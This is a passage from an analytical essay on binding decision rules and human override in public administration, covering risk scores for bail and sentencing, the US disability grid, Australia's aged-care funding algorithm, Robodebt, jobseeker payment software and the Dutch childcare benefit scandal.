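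This resembles the selective adherence that Dutch researchers found in their survey of the public, but here the decisions put people in jail. The defendants were similar only in what was recorded about them, so judges may have been reacting to allegations missing from the data. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in pretrial detention once she allowed for different trends between regions. Both findings can be true, because a judge's choice of bail and a person's time in jail are different outcomes.

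### Release without a judge

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky introduced a program that went further than the default. It automatically released people arrested for certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours if their scores were low enough, without bail or a judge's decision. Everyone else still went before a judge, who usually heard the facts from a court officer by telephone and decided within minutes.

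Albright (2025, *No Money Bail, No Problems?*) compared eligible and ineligible people in the same county before and after the program began. Among those eligible, release with no financial conditions rose by 50 percentage points, to more than three times its earlier rate. She contrasts this with a reform studied by Ouss and Stevenson (2023), which left the decision to officials and raised the same kind of release by only 11 points. The effect of an automatic rule does not fade as judges return to old habits, but the two reforms also covered different places and defendants, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to legal force.

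Eligible people spent 42% fewer hours in jail before trial. The share who missed a court date rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, but that increase could be due to chance. For each extra missed court date, the group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in jail.

The downsides were concentrated among people who would otherwise have had to pay for release. Of those who would have come to court under the old system, 12% now missed a date. A careful judge would presumably have identified some of them, but the program had no step where anyone could do so. But 47% of the people who no longer had to pay got out within a day when they otherwise would not have. Most of them had owed only a few hundred dollars.

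### Virginia's advisory score

Virginia gives judges a score when they sentence people for certain non-violent felonies and recommends diverting those with low scores from prison or jail, but judges may ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges diverted 34% of defendants before the state introduced the score and 33% afterwards. When the score recommended diversion, the median judge followed the recommendation only about 40% of the time. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, also found that judges varied greatly in how they used the score and disagreed about its value.

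*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores changed who went to prison, and that people with high scores got longer sentences while those with low scores got shorter ones. It found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

This is partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less to blame. An auditor who measured only reoffending would count many of these overrides as mistakes. If the state made the score binding, more young people would go to prison, and the auditor would record an improvement. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the purpose of the sentence, a problem that also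 arose with the Harris County magistrates.

### The disability table

The US Social Security Administration has to decide whether people who can no longer do their old jobs could do any other work. It used to rely mainly on vocational experts, who testified about suitable jobs case by case and sometimes treated similar people differently. Since 1979 it has used a set of tables, known as the grid, that turn a person's age, education, skills and remaining capacity for work into a result. One row, slightly simplified, reads as follows.

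| Rule | Capacity for work | Age | Education | Previous work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201.14 | Sedentary | 50–54 | High school, with no direct route into skilled work | Skilled or semi-skilled, but skills not transferable | Disabled |

The grid determines the result only if a person matches every column. It is based on limits on strength, such as how much someone can lift or how long she can stand. If depression or poor eyesight also restricts her, and her limits on strength alone would not make her disabled, the official may use the grid only as a framework and often has to hear a vocational expert. Officials also may not apply the age bands mechanically to someone within a few months of the next band.

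Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, challenged the grid after an official found that she could still do light work and the grid classified her as not disabled. A court of appeals agreed with her that the agency had to name particular jobs she could do. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court held instead that the agency had to assess each claimant's abilities individually, on evidence from a hearing, but could use a general rule to decide whether suitable jobs existed in the national economy. That answer is the same for every claimant, so arguing it at each hearing would have burdened the agency needlessly. Kaplow's point about frequency applies to this part of the decision. Campbell could also have offered evidence that the grid did not fit her.

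The grid is a weaker test of binding force than Booker or Kentucky's reforms because it took effect nationwide at once, leaving no comparison group. But it does show how much can depend on the official even when a rule is binding. Sedentary work involves lifting at most 10 pounds, while light work involves lifting up to 20 pounds and often a good deal of standing. If the official decides that the person in the row above can do light work, the result changes to "not disabled". The grid ensures that officials who make the same findings reach the same result, but their findings may differ even when they hear the same description of back pain. The agency's eCAT program records these findings, but officials still use judgment to make them.

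### The price of consistency

A binding rule can make decisions more consistent but less suited to individual cases, and researchers can measure the first effect more easily. None of the studies of Booker shows whether sentences suited offenders better once the guidelines became advisory, because people disagree about what a suitable sentence is. In a 2010 survey by the Sentencing Commission, 75% of federal trial judges said that advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred binding ones. These judges know the cases well, but the change had given them more power, which may have influenced their answers.

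The delegation model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much better the fit would have to be. In that model, harm is the square of the error, so the loss from differences between judges was 2.6², or about 7, before Booker and 5.3², or about 28, after the 2007 rulings. If binding ranges missed the right sentence by a further σ months, and free judges removed this error entirely, discretion would be better only if σ² exceeded 21, a typical error of more than about 4.6 months. If free judges removed only half of σ², the typical error would have to exceed 6.5 months.

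Nobody has measured σ, and in the bail data of Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, most judges who departed from a recommendation made the fit worse. The case for binding recommendations is therefore strongest where officials disagree widely and have little information beyond what the rule already uses. It is weak where the law has an aim that the recommendation does not account for, as with Virginia's young offenders.

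A binding rule's worst errors also tend to fall near its boundaries. In Kentucky, release was the default for a defendant who scored 13 but not for one who scored 14. The person in the disability table, who is 52, would be found "not disabled" at 47 with the same health, schooling and work history. The more that depends on a boundary, the more reason a sympathetic official has to shade a finding so that someone qualifies.

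Smaller steps between the home-care authority's levels would reduce that temptation and the harm from an honest mistake. The authority could introduce them without making the score less binding.

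## What official inquiries found

Australia has run a real version of the home-care authority's binding score since November 2025. Assessors record what an older person can do, software computes how much help the government will fund, and the assessors have no power to change the result. Inquiries into three earlier failures describe other ways in which law and software can go wrong together. From 2022 to 2024, Australian software cancelled unemployment payments even though Parliament had just required an official to make that decision. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a calculation with no legal basis to claim debts from welfare recipients. Dutch tax officials reclaimed whole years of childcare benefit over small gaps in parents' paperwork, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this until 2019.

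| Case | Who could override | Who could change the rule | What tribunals or courts did | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged care | Nobody at the assessment | Government and Parliament | Courts have had little visible part | Limited review route due January 2027 |
| Jobseekers | Officials in law, nobody in practice | The departments running the software | Did not bring the fault to light | July 2024 |
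| Robodebt | Staff, if the person supplied payslips | Government | Tribunal rejected debts from 2017, court in 2019 | November 2019 |
| Dutch benefits | Nobody, on the court's reading | Parliament, or the court itself | Upheld the strict reading | October 2019 |

Inquiries like these start from a failure, so these four cannot show how often systems without a working override go wrong, or whether they do worse than human assessors with full discretion. No committee investigates the automated Dutch tax returns in years when few people complain. The selection probably also makes software look worse than people, because a faulty formula that harms thousands of people in the same way is more likely to reach the newspapers than the varied mistakes of careless assessors, which nobody adds up. Inquiries are better at establishing who knew about a fault, who had the power to correct it and how long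 they took.

### From an interview to a funding level

The Australian program, Support at Home, pays for services that let older people stay out of residential care. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which combines 11 separately validated instruments covering physical, cognitive and social needs. One algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels. Another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* lists yearly funding of A$10,731 for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8. An error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

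The tool does not learn from data. *Aged care single assessment system*, by Australia's national audit office (ANAO), describes it as a rules-based algorithm. Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament the tool contains no artificial intelligence. A rules-based tool is easier to explain in principle, but the department did not publish information about the funding algorithm until October 2026.

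Experts set the scores by estimating how much support a person with given answers would need. It would have been better to record which services people at each level of need received and whether they then did well, but the Hindustan Times article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. The article also warns that the error rates of the 11 instruments compound. If each were wrong for 5% of people, independently of the others, about 43% of applicants would have at least one mistake (1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43). Fewer would get the wrong level, because one small mistake may not move a person into a different level and two mistakes can cancel out.

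### Why assessors lost the last word

The health department's early guidance promised assessors an override function, but the department removed it before the tool went live. According to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026), Senate hearings revealed that the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates about the removal. *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a party release from The Nationals, reports that officials also confirmed the algorithm in use had never had a live trial.

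The ban on assessors overriding the automated result had surprisingly little legal basis. Scarr pointed out in *Senate Speech* that the user guide for assessors forbids overrides, while the rule behind the classification does not mention them. That omission does not help assessors much, because they need a legal power to substitute their own decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, later concluded that the law gave them no such power.

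The government has a serious argument for the ban, which is that aged-care money is limited and standard treatment shares it out consistently and fairly. If assessors differ as much as the Harris County magistrates did, letting them override results freely would make an applicant's funding depend on which assessor she got, and each generous decision could lengthen someone else's wait. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026.

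A shortage of money does not fully explain the queue, however. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament, told the House that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae blamed providers' limited capacity. If he is right, carers' hours are scarcer than money, and consistency still matters because somebody has to allocate those hours. But according to figures Sharkie cited from Ageing Australia, which represents providers, the sector could have served 30,000 more people.

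Consistent results also depend on assessors entering consistent answers, and the ban may have made those answers less reliable. In February 2026 an assessor described in an online forum how she manipulated inputs to get better results for clients (HelloCare, 2026). She also approved other assessors' work, and wrote that some of them recorded clinically inaccurate information that affected the outcome. This is one person's account, but it fits the Dutch evidence that discretion can be hidden in how facts are recorded.

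### Requests for review

Published counts of people who asked for a review differ mainly because journalists and politicians quoted them at different times. About 800 people had asked by mid-April 2026, 989 by early June and more than 1,000 by 2 July. The previous system received 170 requests in all of 2024–25. The monthly rate rose about tenfold, from 14 to 141. Politicians described a nearly sixfold rise, comparing seven months of requests under the new system with twelve under the old one. Some of the increase may reflect publicity and the change of program rather than worse decisions.

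Reviewers had dealt with 606 of the 989 requests by early June, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. They affirmed 92 decisions, varied or set aside 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing. Applicants withdrew another 215. These outcomes account for 541 requests, leaving 65 unexplained.

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or changed. That is a high proportion, but people who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than people who don't. The 215 withdrawals are harder to interpret, because some applicants may have given up and others may have got what they wanted through a new assessment.

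The government has cited the low rate of formal reviews as evidence that the tool works well. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of about 200,000 a year, fewer than 1% of people assessed asked for a review. Others in the sector reply that older people and their families find the process difficult and unfamiliar, HelloCare reports. People who don't know how the software reached their score also have trouble saying what is wrong with it. The low rate could therefore mean either that the tool works well or that people harmed by its errors seldom complain.

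### The Senate's bill

In June 2026 the government began to make exceptions without giving assessors an override. It announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, a progressive condition whose urgency the tool had repeatedly missed. The department also let delegates, the officials who check assessments last, send an assessment back once if they found an error. If the corrected answers produced a different funding level, the assessor's manager would choose between the two results (HelloCare, 2026). Before this, an applicant might have needed a 90-day review to correct a data-entry mistake.

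These exceptions show that the government could change the rule quickly once it wanted to, and that it did so for a disease with organised and sympathetic advocates. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, argued that they proved the whole tool was not working. That conclusion is too strong, because a tool can suit most people and still fail those whose health declines unusually fast.

Ruston's bill, co-sponsored by the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, would give the decision back to assessors. It would also require decision letters to explain how the assessor used the tool and what part professional judgment played. Anyone assessed under the program since 1 November 2025 could ask for a new assessment if they believed the algorithm had got it wrong.

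Accounts of the bill differ on whether assessors could lower a level as well as raise it. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes a power to overturn results that have "under‑identified" a person's needs or priority, which suggests assessors could only raise levels. But Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, quotes supporting documents that say the assessor "retains authority to record an assessment outcome based on their professional judgment", which does not limit assessors to raising levels. HelloCare likewise describes a power to vary "inaccurate" results. The bill therefore probably allows both, although its supporters have spoken almost entirely about people who got too little.

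Rae said the bill would cost A$6–11 billion and lengthen waits by around five months, claims that Egan (2026) calls unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. Support at Home had about 390,000 people on ongoing packages in mid-2026, and the average step between levels is about A$9,600. If A$6 billion were a yearly cost, it would come to more than A$15,000 per person, and assessors would have to raise almost everyone by at least one level. Spread over four years, it would come to about A$3,800 per person a year, and assessors would have to raise roughly 40% of people by one level. Both calculations assume that assessors would rarely lower anyone's level. The estimated delay may rest partly on the right to a new assessment, since around 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

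The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with only Labor voting against it. Labor is in government and has the numbers to block the bill in the House of Representatives. The next month, the Senate agreed to a Greens motion against automated assessments, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation*, but such a motion does not change the law.

On the morning of the vote, Rae proposed instead that delegates could refer a case to the head of the department, who could then exercise discretion over the result. He expected this to help only a "small number of people for whom the tool doesn't neatly capture their needs".

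Like the confined override in the break-even example, his plan has delegates pick the cases that someone else may change. It could work well if delegates recognise errors and the department answers promptly. At 200,000 assessments a year, referring 1% would produce 2,000 cases, or about eight every working day. But anyone deciding them in Canberra would have to rely on the file, and would know about a scorched pan only if the assessor had written it down.

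### The Ombudsman's findings on aged care

Anderson's office began investigating in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and rising prices among the program settings that were all too often accelerating older people's decline.

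In a report published on 26 October, Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to Orange City Life, he doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created, or had known what framework it was supposed to create. The confusion over the user guide and the rule is consistent with that doubt.

Several of the ombudsman's criticisms concern checks that would be necessary whoever made the final decision. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of a Guardian article, reports that the department had not made sure that all assessors held the clinical qualifications it required. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the department had also made too little use of complaints to detect faults. Letting unqualified assessors override the algorithm would hardly improve their decisions,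 so the finding about qualifications gives the bill only limited support.

The department defended the tool's development, saying it had tried the questions in 22,000 live assessments in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to guide changes to the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Trials of the questions also reveal little about the formula that later converts the answers into funding.

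According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people got the wrong one. Ageing Australia had supplied more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, but these came from people with a reason to complain. One family told Anderson that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such cases show that the system can fail badly, but not what share of its outputs is wrong. Without that figure, nobody can work out how accurate assessors would have to be for a general override power to reduce errors.

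His case for an override therefore depends more on law and fairness than on the number of errors. When an assessor believes a result is clinically wrong, someone with authority ought to be able to consider her reasons, however rare such cases are. He recommended that the law let delegates replace a decision that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The first ground could justify reducing someone's help as well as increasing it, but the second would rarely justify a reduction.

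The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower route for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, fourteen months after the tool became mandatory. Anderson doubted that the plan announced in July would be enough. The government has also promised to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of 2027. That review could supply the missing evidence on accuracy if the reviewers reassess a random sample of people and compare their results with the software's.

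In November 2026 the Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations, according to Head Topics. The committee asked the government to change the law so that a human can intervene at the point of assessment. Neither a referral to the head of the department nor a later review would achieve this. Some committee members had already voted for Ruston's bill, so the committee's view was unsurprising.

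### A discretion missing from the software

In 2022 Parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel jobseekers' payments, as the Senate later wanted for aged care, but the change made no difference for more than two years. Australians on unemployment payments must meet "mutual obligations", such as completing set activities. Under the new law, an official who found that someone had no reasonable excuse for failing to meet them still had to decide whether cancelling the payment was the right response.

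The software did not include this second decision. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the system cancelled the payment automatically once it recorded a failure. The process had no step for officials to consider whether to cancel, so nobody exercised the discretion at all, unlike in *British Oxygen*, where the officials at least listened before applying their policy.

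The mistake began when people at the employment department assumed that the team drafting the law also understood how the automated system worked. They had intended the amendment to require no rework of existing systems. But a new discretion is bound to require rework, because the software has to stop and wait for someone's decision.

The fault went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers found it while advising on something else. The department did not pause cancellations until July 2024, almost ten months later. That delay is harder to excuse than the first seventeen months, because the department had been warned. Anderson found the agencies' conduct contrary to law and said losing this income was likely to have a "profound, if not catastrophic" effect on people.

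IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the agencies' own quality checks missed the fault for over two years. An auditor who checks only whether software follows its specification will approve every cancellation if the specification is out of date. The override rate would have been a better warning. Parliament had just told officials to consider letting some people keep their payments. Officials using that discretion would sometimes have done so, and a rate of zero month after month should have prompted someone to ask why.

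People who lost their payments could not easily discover the problem. A recipient may read in a cancellation letter that she did not meet an obligation, and she may know that this is true. But she has no obvious way to find out that an official should also have considered her circumstances and did not.

The employment department accepted all of Anderson's recommendations in 2025. It is reviewing the affected cases one by one, paying compensation, and keeping automated cancellation switched off until the system complies with the law. But it had still not created the protections for users of its digital services that Parliament required in 2022.

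### Robodebt

The jobseekers' software broke the law because it was not updated when the law changed, but the calculation behind Robodebt never had a legal basis. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2016 the government compared the income recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If someone did not supply fortnightly details, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the period.

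Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and then lost her job. For the next 13 fortnights, she received benefits and correctly reported no income. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and would calculate a debt.

Officials had previously used averaging only as a last resort, because their own guidelines recognised that it was likely to overstate debts. They had often obtained pay records directly from employers. Under the new scheme, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. Staff could correct a debt if the recipient produced them. Many people never saw the first letter because it went to an old address, and when they didn't reply, the department averaged their income.

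The first official inquiry missed the main problem, which was whether averaging was lawful. In April 2017 the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, criticised the unclear letters, the missing telephone number and poor staff training, according to The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017). He also learned that the department had not modelled how often averaging would overstate debts. But he found that the system could calculate debts correctly when it had the right data, and he did not declare averaging unlawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The later royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal position.

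The Administrative Appeals Tribunal had already identified the legal flaw. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, held that an annual average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and that the government had to prove the debt. He and other members set aside debts on this ground. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a loss would have been public and more influential. First-level decisions were unpublished and settled only the case at hand, so the government could keep sending the same kind of demand to other people after losing a case.

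Correcting errors one case at a time is normally acceptable when they differ from case to case, but it works badly when the same formula produces all of them, unless the agency has to respond to repeated losses.

Deanna Amato, with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, took her case to the Federal Court instead. The government had claimed more than A$2,700 from her and seized her tax refund. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. Eight days later it consented to orders declaring that her averaged debt had no proper basis, so the court never had to decide a contested argument. The prospect of a public judgment seems to have made the government change course, which the tribunal's decisions had not done. By then the scheme had run for 40 months, 32 of them after Carney's first decision.

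The government later agreed to repay what it had collected. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. In her July 2023 report, Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". One of her many recommendations was that the tribunal publish significant first-level decisions on social security.

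Holmes also recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms in a form that independent experts can examine, and that a body be responsible for monitoring automated decisions. Anderson found in 2026 that the health department had not followed these recommendations when it introduced the aged-care tool. The department's publication of 6 October came less than three weeks before his report, and he was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

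### A court that upheld the harsh reading

Robodebt ended once the government faced a court challenge, but Dutch parents who went to court usually lost. The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance and checks the family's entitlement afterwards. Parents must pay part of the childcare cost. If a family could not prove it had paid its whole share, the tax authority treated it as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the full year's benefit.

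For example, a parent who received €10,000 towards care costing €12,000, but could prove she had paid only €1,800 of her own €2,000 share, would have had to repay the full €10,000 under the all-or-nothing approach. If the authority had reduced her benefit in proportion to the unproven cost, she would have had to repay about €170.

Software contributed to the affair but did not produce these results by itself. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose applications for manual checks, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials who checked a high-risk file did not learn why the model had selected it. They might still have cleared a family that the model had wrongly flagged, but if they found a gap in the paperwork, they had to reclaim the full amount under the accepted reading of the law.

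This reading came from a statute under which a person owed the amount to be recovered "in its entirety". The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held for years that the wording allowed no discretion, and district courts mostly followed it. Parents could therefore get an independent hearing and lose for the same reason they had lost at the tax office. In August 2017 the national ombudsman reported on about 230 families whose benefits the authority had stopped and called for compensation, but the court kept its position for another two years.

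On 23 October 2019 the Division reversed its position and held that the authority could weigh a family's interests before reclaiming money, and could award benefit in proportion to the costs that parents had actually paid. Parliament had not amended the relevant provisions. On the new reading, officials had always had the power to recover less than the full amount, although the Division had previously ruled that they did not.

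*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers and officials, but also the parliament that had passed such a harsh law and the judges who had upheld it. The government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation, and many had lost their savings or homes long before the court changed its interpretation of the law.

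The Division then examined its own record and acknowledged in November 2021 that it had kept to the strict line for too long. Its chair, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, apologised to the parents. The judges had valued legal certainty and believed they were doing what parliament wanted. Consistency is usually a virtue in a high court, and it gave officials and lower judges a clear rule to follow. But each new judgment also made the next parent's case seem easier to reject, regardless of how repayment was affecting her family.

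In February 2022 the Division adopted a stricter test for decisions that leave an authority a choice. Judges had previously intervened only if no reasonable authority could have reached the result. They now examine whether a decision was suitable, necessary and balanced in its effect on the person concerned, as closely as the case requires. They have much less room to intervene when an act of parliament clearly prescribes the result, because the Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether such an act is constitutional.
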